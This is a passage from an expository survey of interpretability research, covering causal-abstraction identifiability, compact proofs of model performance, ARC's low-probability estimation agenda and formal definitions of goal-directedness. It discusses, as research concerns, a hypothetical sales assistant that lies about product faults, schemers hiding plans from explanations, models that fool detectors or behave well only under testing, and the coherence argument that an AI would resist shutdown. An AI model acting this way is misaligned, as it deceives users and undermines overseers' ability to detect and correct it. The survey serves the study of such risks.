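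- **Other outputs.** The same maps could link the presence of a carry to changing the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

The checks are evidence only against the carry variable that the search appeared to find. The model may still have a carry variable that it stores non-linearly.

### Many explanations for one small network

The examples so far involve a suspicious map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a network's behaviour can have many explanations even when each variable simply corresponds to a group of neurons. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics and ask whether the usual criteria single out one explanation.

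Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true) and small enough to search exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with the neurons feeding into it. They found 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

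One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Each choice limits how we can interpret the next layer, but many combinations remain consistent.

They also proposed an algorithm first and then searched for groups of neurons that could implement it. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. Passing the causal test therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

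The number of competing explanations grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

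XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is an easy test to pass. Richer tasks may leave fewer explanations, and the number did fall when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute up to four logic gates at once. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

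Some differences between explanations are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider algorithms in which each variable corresponds to its own block of coordinates. They find that the re-descriptions certain to preserve every such correspondence are those that make any invertible change within blocks, however non-linear, and then rearrange the coordinates in any way that keeps track of which block each belongs to. Two researchers who describe the same block with different axes will therefore agree about the effects of setting the whole block.

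This guarantee doesn't extend to changes that mix blocks. Suppose we replace the first of two binary variables with a new one that is 1 when the two differ. Setting the old first variable to 0 now means copying the second variable into the new one, rather than setting it to a fixed value. The re-description of the direct algorithm at the start of this section mixes D1 and the answer in much the same way. Researchers who already have the right blocks can use this result to identify which ambiguities they can ignore, but they can't use it to find the blocks.

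### Accepting several explanations

One could also deny that an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic position that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. They report that Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds in the dispute over the interpretability illusion.

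Geiger, Harding and Icard take a similar view of the theorem on unrestricted maps, which strengthens an objection that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised against early definitions of computation. Definitions of goals face a parallel problem, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Geiger, Harding and Icard still keep their broad definition of implementation, because the map shows how to control the network and lets people change one variable while leaving the others alone.

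On their account, a good explanation also has to cover cases that nobody has observed. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, they often want to know how that behaviour will change with further training, and the task may have no precise boundary. A child who has learned the pairwise algorithm using shapes and faces should also succeed with arrows, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". The table in the proof doesn't support such a prediction, because someone has to supply the right answer for each new combination.

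This answer works well for the lookup table but is incomplete for parasite features. A parasite feature may give reliable control on new inputs of the same kind, since both of its directions are real. Predictions based on it fail when the two directions don't change together, for example when researchers remove the feature or observe the unedited model. Prediction can separate good explanations from bad ones only if the tests include such cases.

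The pragmatic position also depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations agree on every case that matters, keeping both is harmless. But alignment arguments usually concern untested conditions, where explanations that fit the existing evidence may disagree.

### A hypothetical deception variable

Suppose researchers report that a sales assistant built on a language model "contains a deception variable". They collected prompts on which the model lied about a product's faults and prompts on which it told the truth. They then used DAS to find a direction in one layer. Swapping the activation along that direction turned lies into true answers, or true answers into lies, in 95% of held-out cases. The result shows that an edit can control the model's answers to prompts like these. People might also conclude that the direction could be used to detect lies, and that removing it would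 make the model honest.

The researchers should first repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If they used a non-linear map and the copy also scored 95%, the original result would be almost no evidence of what the model had learned. They should also test the map on a different kind of lie, such as lies about the model's own mistakes. These lies would correspond to the new names in the Pythia experiment, whereas more questions about the same products would not.

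A linear map that passed these checks could still have found a parasite feature. Perhaps every prompt that led to a lie also mentioned a sales target. One direction might then encode whether a target was mentioned, while another controls whether the model describes the product favourably. A map that combined the two would make the swaps come out as predicted. Used as a lie detector, the combined feature would flag honest conversations that mention targets and miss lies told for other reasons. Using it to control the model might work only for product descriptions.

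To check for this, the researchers could test prompts with targets but no lies and prompts with lies but no targets. They could remove the direction and see whether the model lied less often, although another part of the model might compensate. They could also link the same direction to an unrelated output, such as answering in French. If that worked just as well, the original success would be much weaker evidence of a deception variable.

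The name given to the variable needs testing too. "The model is deceiving the user", "the model is playing a character" and "the prompt rewards a false statement" could all predict the same swap results in the original data. Their predictions differ when a novelist asks for a dishonest character's dialogue, and when a model lies although nothing in the prompt rewards it. Anyone arguing that the model will be honest in untested situations needs to know which description is right, because the three make different predictions there, but a company that only wants to stop false claims about its products may not.

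A failed search would also be hard to interpret. If a search over rotations finds no deception variable, the model might still store one non-linearly, as Llama might store the carry. A more powerful map would make the search less likely to miss such a variable, but also more likely to find one in a model that has none.

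## Explanations that yield a proof about behaviour

Using an explanation to prove something about the network is a stricter test than swapping activations. Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who has that understanding should be able to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with far less computation. By this standard, an explanation is good to the extent that it gives a short proof of a tight bound. The lookup table that makes any algorithm pass the causal test would fail this one, because it has an entry for every pair of inputs and so saves no computation.

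*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this standard. Its theorems state that a network's average score on a given distribution of inputs is at least some number b. Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the program never returns more than the true average. The argument is short and applies to every network of the same design, whatever its weights, so the program's running time is a good measure of the proof's length.

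A program that always returns 0 satisfies the definition, but its bound is vacuous. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can judge an explanation from any source, and that it rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

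The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. For example, when the input is 5, 20, 23, 22, the head gives about 76% of its attention to 23, 22% to 22, 2% to 20 and almost none to 5, so 23 contributes most to the output.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. The last column below shows how many free parameters someone who accepts the proof's assumptions would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour.

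| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Parameters left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To cover the input 5, 20, 23, 22, the program checks inputs that keep the largest number (23) and the last number (22) but contain only one other value, such as 5, 5, 23, 22 and 20, 20, 23, 22. If the network gets all of these right, mixing 5s and 20s can't make it wrong. The program therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

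The sub-cubic proofs use the whole explanation. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the program can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee drops to 70%.

Much of the loss in the guarantee comes from bounding different parts of the network separately. Suppose two parts contribute 10 and 0 to the right answer's lead when the last number is even, and 0 and 10 when it is odd. The lead is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. The averaging trick moves the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking minimums, which raises the bound to 10. In the real networks, it doubled the guarantee with no noticeable drawback.

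The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits each network. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone.

### Why small errors loosen the bound

A proof has to allow for the most damaging values a network's unexplained parts could take, whereas causal scrubbing fills those parts in from random inputs. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add 0.01 to a logit or subtract 0.01 from it. If their signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that can't establish independence has to allow for a total of 1. Later layers can also amplify errors. If each layer could at most double an error, the allowance after ten layers would be 1,024 times larger, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

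Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single attention head. Attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and keeping only the main pattern in that product leaves a small error. When they instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. Multiplying the matrices out in full prevents this, but it requires the computation that a short proof is meant to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

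### Two explanations of the same networks

Proofs have also helped to settle a dispute about networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of operations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each operation, and the combination of any two. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group in which order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The networks receive two members of a group and have to output their combination. Most of the experiments used S5, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects.

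Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination. For example, the six rearrangements of three objects correspond to the rotations and reflections that map an equilateral triangle onto itself, each of which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix.

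In their account, the network converts its inputs a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. With the triangle's matrices, the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1. (For modular addition, the same recipe gives the cosines described earlier, apart from a factor of two.)

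Their evidence was strong. In their main S5 network, two representations explained 85% of the variation in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that matched the more important representation's matrix product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, much worse than guessing.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and each of its cosets is the set formed by combining all its members with one fixed member of the larger group. For example, sorting the six rearrangements of three objects by where they move the first object gives three cosets with two members each.

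On this view, each neuron tests one fact about the answer, such as whether the two rearrangements together move the first object to last place. They do so exactly when the first rearrangement puts that object in the position that the second moves to last place. With three objects, a neuron can check whether these two positions match by giving the positions the values −1, 0 and 1 and subtracting one value from the other. The difference is zero only if they match. There are nine such facts for three objects and 25 for five, more than enough to identify the answer.

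Stander and colleagues found that most neurons had almost constant inputs within cosets. Removing the neurons without any such pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S5 networks. Interventions also supported the coset account. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, because a difference of zero stays zero, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, so that a neuron responds to any mismatch, lowered the loss. They found no evidence for the rival account, matrix multiplication, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They argued that most of the evidence previously given for it fitted cosets equally well.

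### Turning the accounts into proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn such accounts into guarantees of accuracy. Their programs work in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
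3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits could shift that lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

A false explanation can't inflate the result, because step 3 allows for every difference between the idealised network and the real one. These are the averages for 100 networks trained on S5:

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Running time |
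|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier accounts. The coset proof guaranteed nothing for any network. The idealised networks favoured the right answers, but by a margin much smaller than their possible difference from the real networks. The coset account doesn't narrow down the weights enough, because many choices give zero when the positions match, including bad ones that also give nearly zero when the positions differ. The representation account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain how ReLUs multiply matrices.

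Their own account combines the two, as the triangle example illustrates. Each matrix in the representation permutes the triangle's corners. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of corners, P and Q, and tests whether the combination of the two moves takes P to Q. It compares the height of P after the first move with the height of Q after the second move is undone, both measured along a fixed direction. If the combination takes P to Q, both heights are of the same corner, so they cancel and the neuron stays off. When the neuron is on, it lowers the logits of answers that take P to Q and raises the others.

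If the corners have heights 1, 0 and −1, the nine neurons together give the right answer a score of 2, and no wrong answer scores more than 0.5. Every pair of inputs produces the same six scores in a different order, so the proof takes little compute because checking one pair checks them all. In S5, the most commonly learned set of "corners" is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and one run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 input pairs.

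Both earlier groups' observations about individual neurons still hold. Each neuron uses a single representation, and its inputs are constant within cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have the corner form. The earlier claims about how the neurons work together did not hold up as full explanations.

The new account also solved the puzzle of why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest set of corners for the more common representation has five members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has ten and needs 100.

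But the guarantee was close to 100% for only about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. On inspection, 45% of the networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction for measuring heights varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of corners had no neuron. Nobody had fully explained these networks, but they had the properties that both earlier groups had described, so the researchers noticed the gap only because their proofs failed.

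Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could therefore have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. With proofs, by contrast, a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it, because whoever translates the informal explanation into a program may do so badly. The coset program may have given a looser bound than necessary.

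Later theory supports part of the combined account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron to a single representation, for any finite group. As in the corner form, the neuron's weights come from transforming one vector and measuring it along one direction, though the theorem doesn't require the vector to be a corner. The theorem assumes neurons that square their inputs and training on every pair. McCracken and colleagues suggest that approximate cosets are the common structure, since modular addition with a prime modulus has no useful exact cosets.

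### Estimating without proving

One response to accumulating errors is to settle for a good estimate instead of a proof. In the example of 100 small terms, an estimator that assumes the signs are independent gives a typical total of 0.1, whereas a proof has to allow for a total of 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on finding the largest number, is trying to make this kind of reasoning precise.

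*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the basic principle of treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, an argument based on this principle can be overturned by a further argument. The paper leaves open whether any estimator can accept the sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

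ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that flags an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Estimating this probability by testing random inputs would take about 10^18 tests, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million. If the conditions instead always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

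Ordinary testing often misses rare failures. A model that fails on one input in a million would probably pass all of 10,000 random tests, but would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the model's structure. Developers could then search for the kinds of input most likely to lead to catastrophe and train the model to lower the probability on those inputs, even if no test had ever produced a catastrophe.

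ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a structural argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average of a function of n bits, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without a reason why the other inputs should be similar, a mechanistic estimator would keep the estimate of 0 for them and return 100/2^n overall. This caution is useful if a model might behave well only during testing. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though.

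### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The expected squared error of sampling with N samples is the variance of the output divided by N, so the estimator must do at least that well in the time N runs of the network would take. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case would do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

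The first version of this conjecture was too permissive, because the "explanation" could simply be the answer. ARC's revised version requires one explanation to support accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. A further version requires an algorithm to find the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training itself.

By the end of 2025, ARC had a method that did as well as sampling at estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear conditions. It also had an algorithm and a proof sketch for MLPs with random weights, and partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

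The method for random MLPs passes summary statistics from layer to layer. For example, if a ReLU's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is about 0.40, and one can calculate this without running the network on any inputs. The method tracks only means, variances, correlations and some higher-order statistics. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that it beats random sampling for wide networks.

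These networks are untrained, however, and according to AIcrowd, the methods break down as networks get deeper. AIcrowd and ARC launched a contest in 2026 to improve them, and ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes in later rounds. Earlier work came closer to the real goal. Jacob Hilton of ARC reported in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

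### The cost for large models

Proofs remain far from practical for current models. The proof for S5 was only three times faster than checking all 14,400 inputs, and people had to work out each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate that work. The method could in principle derive a proof from any model's crosscoder, a tool that breaks down activations at many layers into a shared set of features.

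The resulting bound is too loose to be useful for a whole model, even one with 33 million parameters, though it was informative within a single MLP layer. Each layer's error allowance is the previous layer's allowance, multiplied by the most the current layer could enlarge it, plus new error from interacting features. Automating the proofs therefore doesn't stop errors from accumulating across layers.

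ARC's approach avoids worst-case allowances but needs a way to describe what training has put into a network. In a 2026 overview, ARC says that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. It plans to watch training as it happens, because the structure might be hidden in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program's structure can be hidden by scrambling its code so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs.

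*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that an explanation has limited space, so it must leave out most details that don't affect performance in training. A schemer's hidden plans may be such a detail, but the explanation would have to include them anyway. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director still calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

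### Specifying bad behaviour and the inputs

Proofs and estimates both need a mathematical definition of the behaviour in question, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "deceives the user". ARC suggests building a detector from other AI models, and acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. If that happened, a guarantee about the detector's outputs would be true but offer little protection. According to its 2026 overview, ARC has spent little time recently on what behaviour to reward.

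Mechanistic anomaly detection is a possible way round this. It would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, without needing a full definition of bad behaviour. But ARC says nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture.

Every result also applies to a stated distribution of inputs. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy when all sequences of four numbers are equally likely, which allows nearly 800,000 sequences to produce wrong answers. Someone who could choose the inputs might pick one of those sequences every time. If a new setting makes no input more than 100 times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise at most a hundredfold. A failure rate of 10^−18 would then be at most 10^−16, but a 4.7% limit on errors would rise above 100% and guarantee nothing.

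Nobody can write down the distribution of inputs to a deployed chatbot. ARC would estimate it from samples of real use, arguing that the process that generates the inputs has not been optimised to fool people, whereas a model's weights may have been. That argument is weaker when people deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail, or when the model's actions influence its later inputs.

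## Defining and measuring goal-directedness

"Pursues a goal" also has no agreed mathematical definition. One candidate, from economics, is too broad because every system meets it. On this definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome.

### Why any behaviour maximises something

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch. If we define a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact history of twitches and 0 to every other history, the robot has maximised that function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the general version, that for any history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history above all others. Saying that a system "acts as if it had a goal" therefore excludes no behaviour, and neither does saying that it is "only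 if-then rules" when the number of rules is unlimited.

This matters because of an older argument, the coherence argument. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, the trader pays to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and ends up with the same fruit and three pence less. According to the argument, an advanced AI would not accept such losses, so it would have coherent preferences that a utility function can represent, and would then pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being switched off.

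Rohin Shah objected to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his objection as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. Even the fruit trader maximises a utility function, one that values trading in circles. The trades count as losses only if the trader cares about the fruit and money left at the end, and coherence alone doesn't guarantee that.

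The theorems behind the argument also prove less than people sometimes assume. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited. People try to justify the axioms with separate arguments about losing trades. One of the hardest axioms to justify is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

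An agent might have no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo, and still have none when the Rome trip comes with an extra €10. This isn't exact indifference, because €10 would then settle the matter. One could try to exploit the gap by offering Oslo in exchange for Rome with the €10, and then Rome without the €10 in exchange for Oslo. But the agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. No utility function represents its preferences, yet nobody can exploit it in this way. (Some utility function still fits the record of its choices, since one fits any record.)

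Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah and argues that coherence arguments do imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which Grace defines as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

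Another defence of the coherence argument is that developers usually grade systems on results. A system that valued going in circles would score badly, so training would tend to remove that preference. This may well be right, but the premise that the system cares about outcomes then rests on a claim about training rather than on coherence. That claim needs evidence about what training selects, as the counting argument for scheming does.

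### Agents and devices

A useful definition of goal-directedness has to exclude some systems. A very small world is enough to compare definitions that meet this requirement. For example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, sees whether some cheese is on the left or the right, and moves one square. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time.

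Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent chooses the actions that best serve some utility function, apart from occasional mistakes. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over agents with different goals and error rates, and M_device is the same average over devices.

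Suppose we watch the mouse ten times, five with the cheese on each side, and it goes towards the cheese four times out of five for each side. Assume that cheese is the only candidate goal and that every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of this record is then 1/495 if the mouse is an agent, and 1/900 if it is a device with a separate unknown tendency for each position of the cheese. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mouse is an agent is now about 65%. If the mouse had gone right all ten times, the probabilities of the record would be 1/2,772 and 1/36, and the probability that it is an agent would be only about 1%.

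The agent explanation does better for the first mouse because one goal covers both positions, while a device needs a rule for each. The advantage grows with the number of rules. Suppose a maze has 100 junctions, each with one path that leads towards the cheese and one that doesn't, and a mouse takes the path towards the cheese every time. The probability of this record is 1/101 under the agent explanation and 1/2^100 for a device with a separate rule for each junction, so the odds favour an agent by about 10^28 to 1.

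The maze also shows how this method deals with trivial utility functions. If we count every possible combination of turns as a goal, there are 2^100 goals, and averaging over all of them gives the record a probability of exactly 1/2^100. The odds are even, so the record is no evidence either way about whether the mouse is an agent. A goal helps explain behaviour only if it comes from a list much shorter than the list of possible behaviours.

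Orseau and colleagues tested the method on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices could react only to the cell in front and their own last move. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. The odds still favoured an agent when the object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. The method classified running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of a device.

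One route, which headed for a balloon and then turned towards another, looked like an agent's only if the candidates included agents that change their minds. Otherwise it looked like a device's. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the candidates considered, and treat it as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

### Adapting to different consequences

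In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, so the method might classify it as an agent. They propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) when its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

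Their formal version uses a causal model in which every variable has a mechanism, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. For the mouse, let D be its move and U whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism of U includes where the cheese tends to be. The policy responds to the mechanism of U if

P(policy | do(mechanism of U = m)) ≠ P(policy | do(mechanism of U = m′))

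for some pair of settings m and m′, with all other mechanisms held fixed. "Do" means that the experimenter forces the mechanism to that setting.

Two further checks identify D as a decision made for the sake of U. First, the response must persist when U no longer affects anything else, which shows that the mouse doesn't want the cheese only as a means to something else. Second, the response must disappear when the mouse's moves no longer affect anything, which shows that the mouse adapts because its moves have consequences.

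In Kenton and colleagues' example, the mouse can't see the cheese and the floor is icy. A move succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the mouse the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it goes left, 30%. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if moves usually go the wrong way, left becomes the better choice, and an agent that has learned about the change will switch.

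The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, which an experimenter can't determine from the 80% figure for the first mouse. The experimenter would have to change something, for example by reversing the controls so that stepping left moves the mouse right. The mouse would then need many trials to learn this before the experimenter checked whether its policy had changed.

A thermostat isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if the heater cooled the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

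### Predicting behaviour better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of degree called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's behaviour. For each utility function, they consider a family of model policies that choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is

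MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(D) − ln(1/n))]

π_β(D) is the probability that the model policy assigns to the action the system took, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

For the mouse, let the utility be 1 with cheese and −1 without. The model policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour has β = ln 2 and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two actions.

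Multiplying the utilities by 10 doesn't change the MEG score, and a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident, not whether the mouse likes cheese.

When the utility function is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions and take the highest goal-directedness score. If the class included functions that depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, which would bring back the triviality problem. MacDermott and colleagues therefore restrict the utility function to other variables, such as the state of the environment. They add that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

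The score depends heavily on which variables the researchers choose. A mouse that always goes right scores 0 when measured with respect to the cheese, but 0.69 with respect to its own position. A low score may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong variables.

MEG can also give a narrower goal a higher score than the real one. MacDermott and colleagues trained policies to reach a goal area at the edge of a grid while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the area from one square to three, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because an easier task gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The best score found among other utility functions stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

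### A mouse on which the definitions disagree

The table applies all three definitions to mice in the three-square world.

| Mouse | MEG for cheese | Probability of an agent after ten trials | Agent according to Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 65% | only if it would adapt |
| Always goes towards the cheese, by a fixed rule | 0.69 | 77% | no |
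| Always goes towards the cheese, and relearns if the controls change | 0.69 | 77% | yes |
| Always goes right, by a fixed rule | 0 | 1% | no |

The definitions differ on whether the mouse that reaches the cheese by a fixed rule is goal-directed. MEG and the Bayesian odds can't distinguish it from the mouse that relearns, because the two mice behave identically until someone changes the controls. If the controls are reversed, the mouse with the fixed rule misses the cheese every time, while the other soon learns to reach it again. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it is measured, and suggest that measuring it under interventions might fix this.

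They object that Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't determine what counts as a mechanism. A researcher could model the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees, or as a mechanism that the mouse's policy adapts to. The causal structure is essentially the same in both models, but the method finds an agent only in the second.

The ambiguity between a fixed policy reacting to its input and an agent adapting is important for language models. A deployed model's weights may be frozen, but a user can tell it in the prompt that its actions now have different consequences. If it then acts differently, both descriptions could apply. Knowing which changes the model responds to is more useful for predicting what it will do in new conditions than choosing between the descriptions.

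### Ability and effort in language models

Language models often fail because a task is too hard for them, so a low score on any behavioural measure is hard to interpret. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to separate ability from effort. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains that Everitt's team first measures the relevant abilities in controlled settings, then calculates the best behaviour possible with those abilities and compares the model's actual behaviour with it. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of long tasks. If its measured skills would let it complete only 60%, its failures aren't evidence of a weak goal, but if they would let it complete 90%, it isn't fully using them.

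Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in this sense differed measurably from performance and generalised across tasks.

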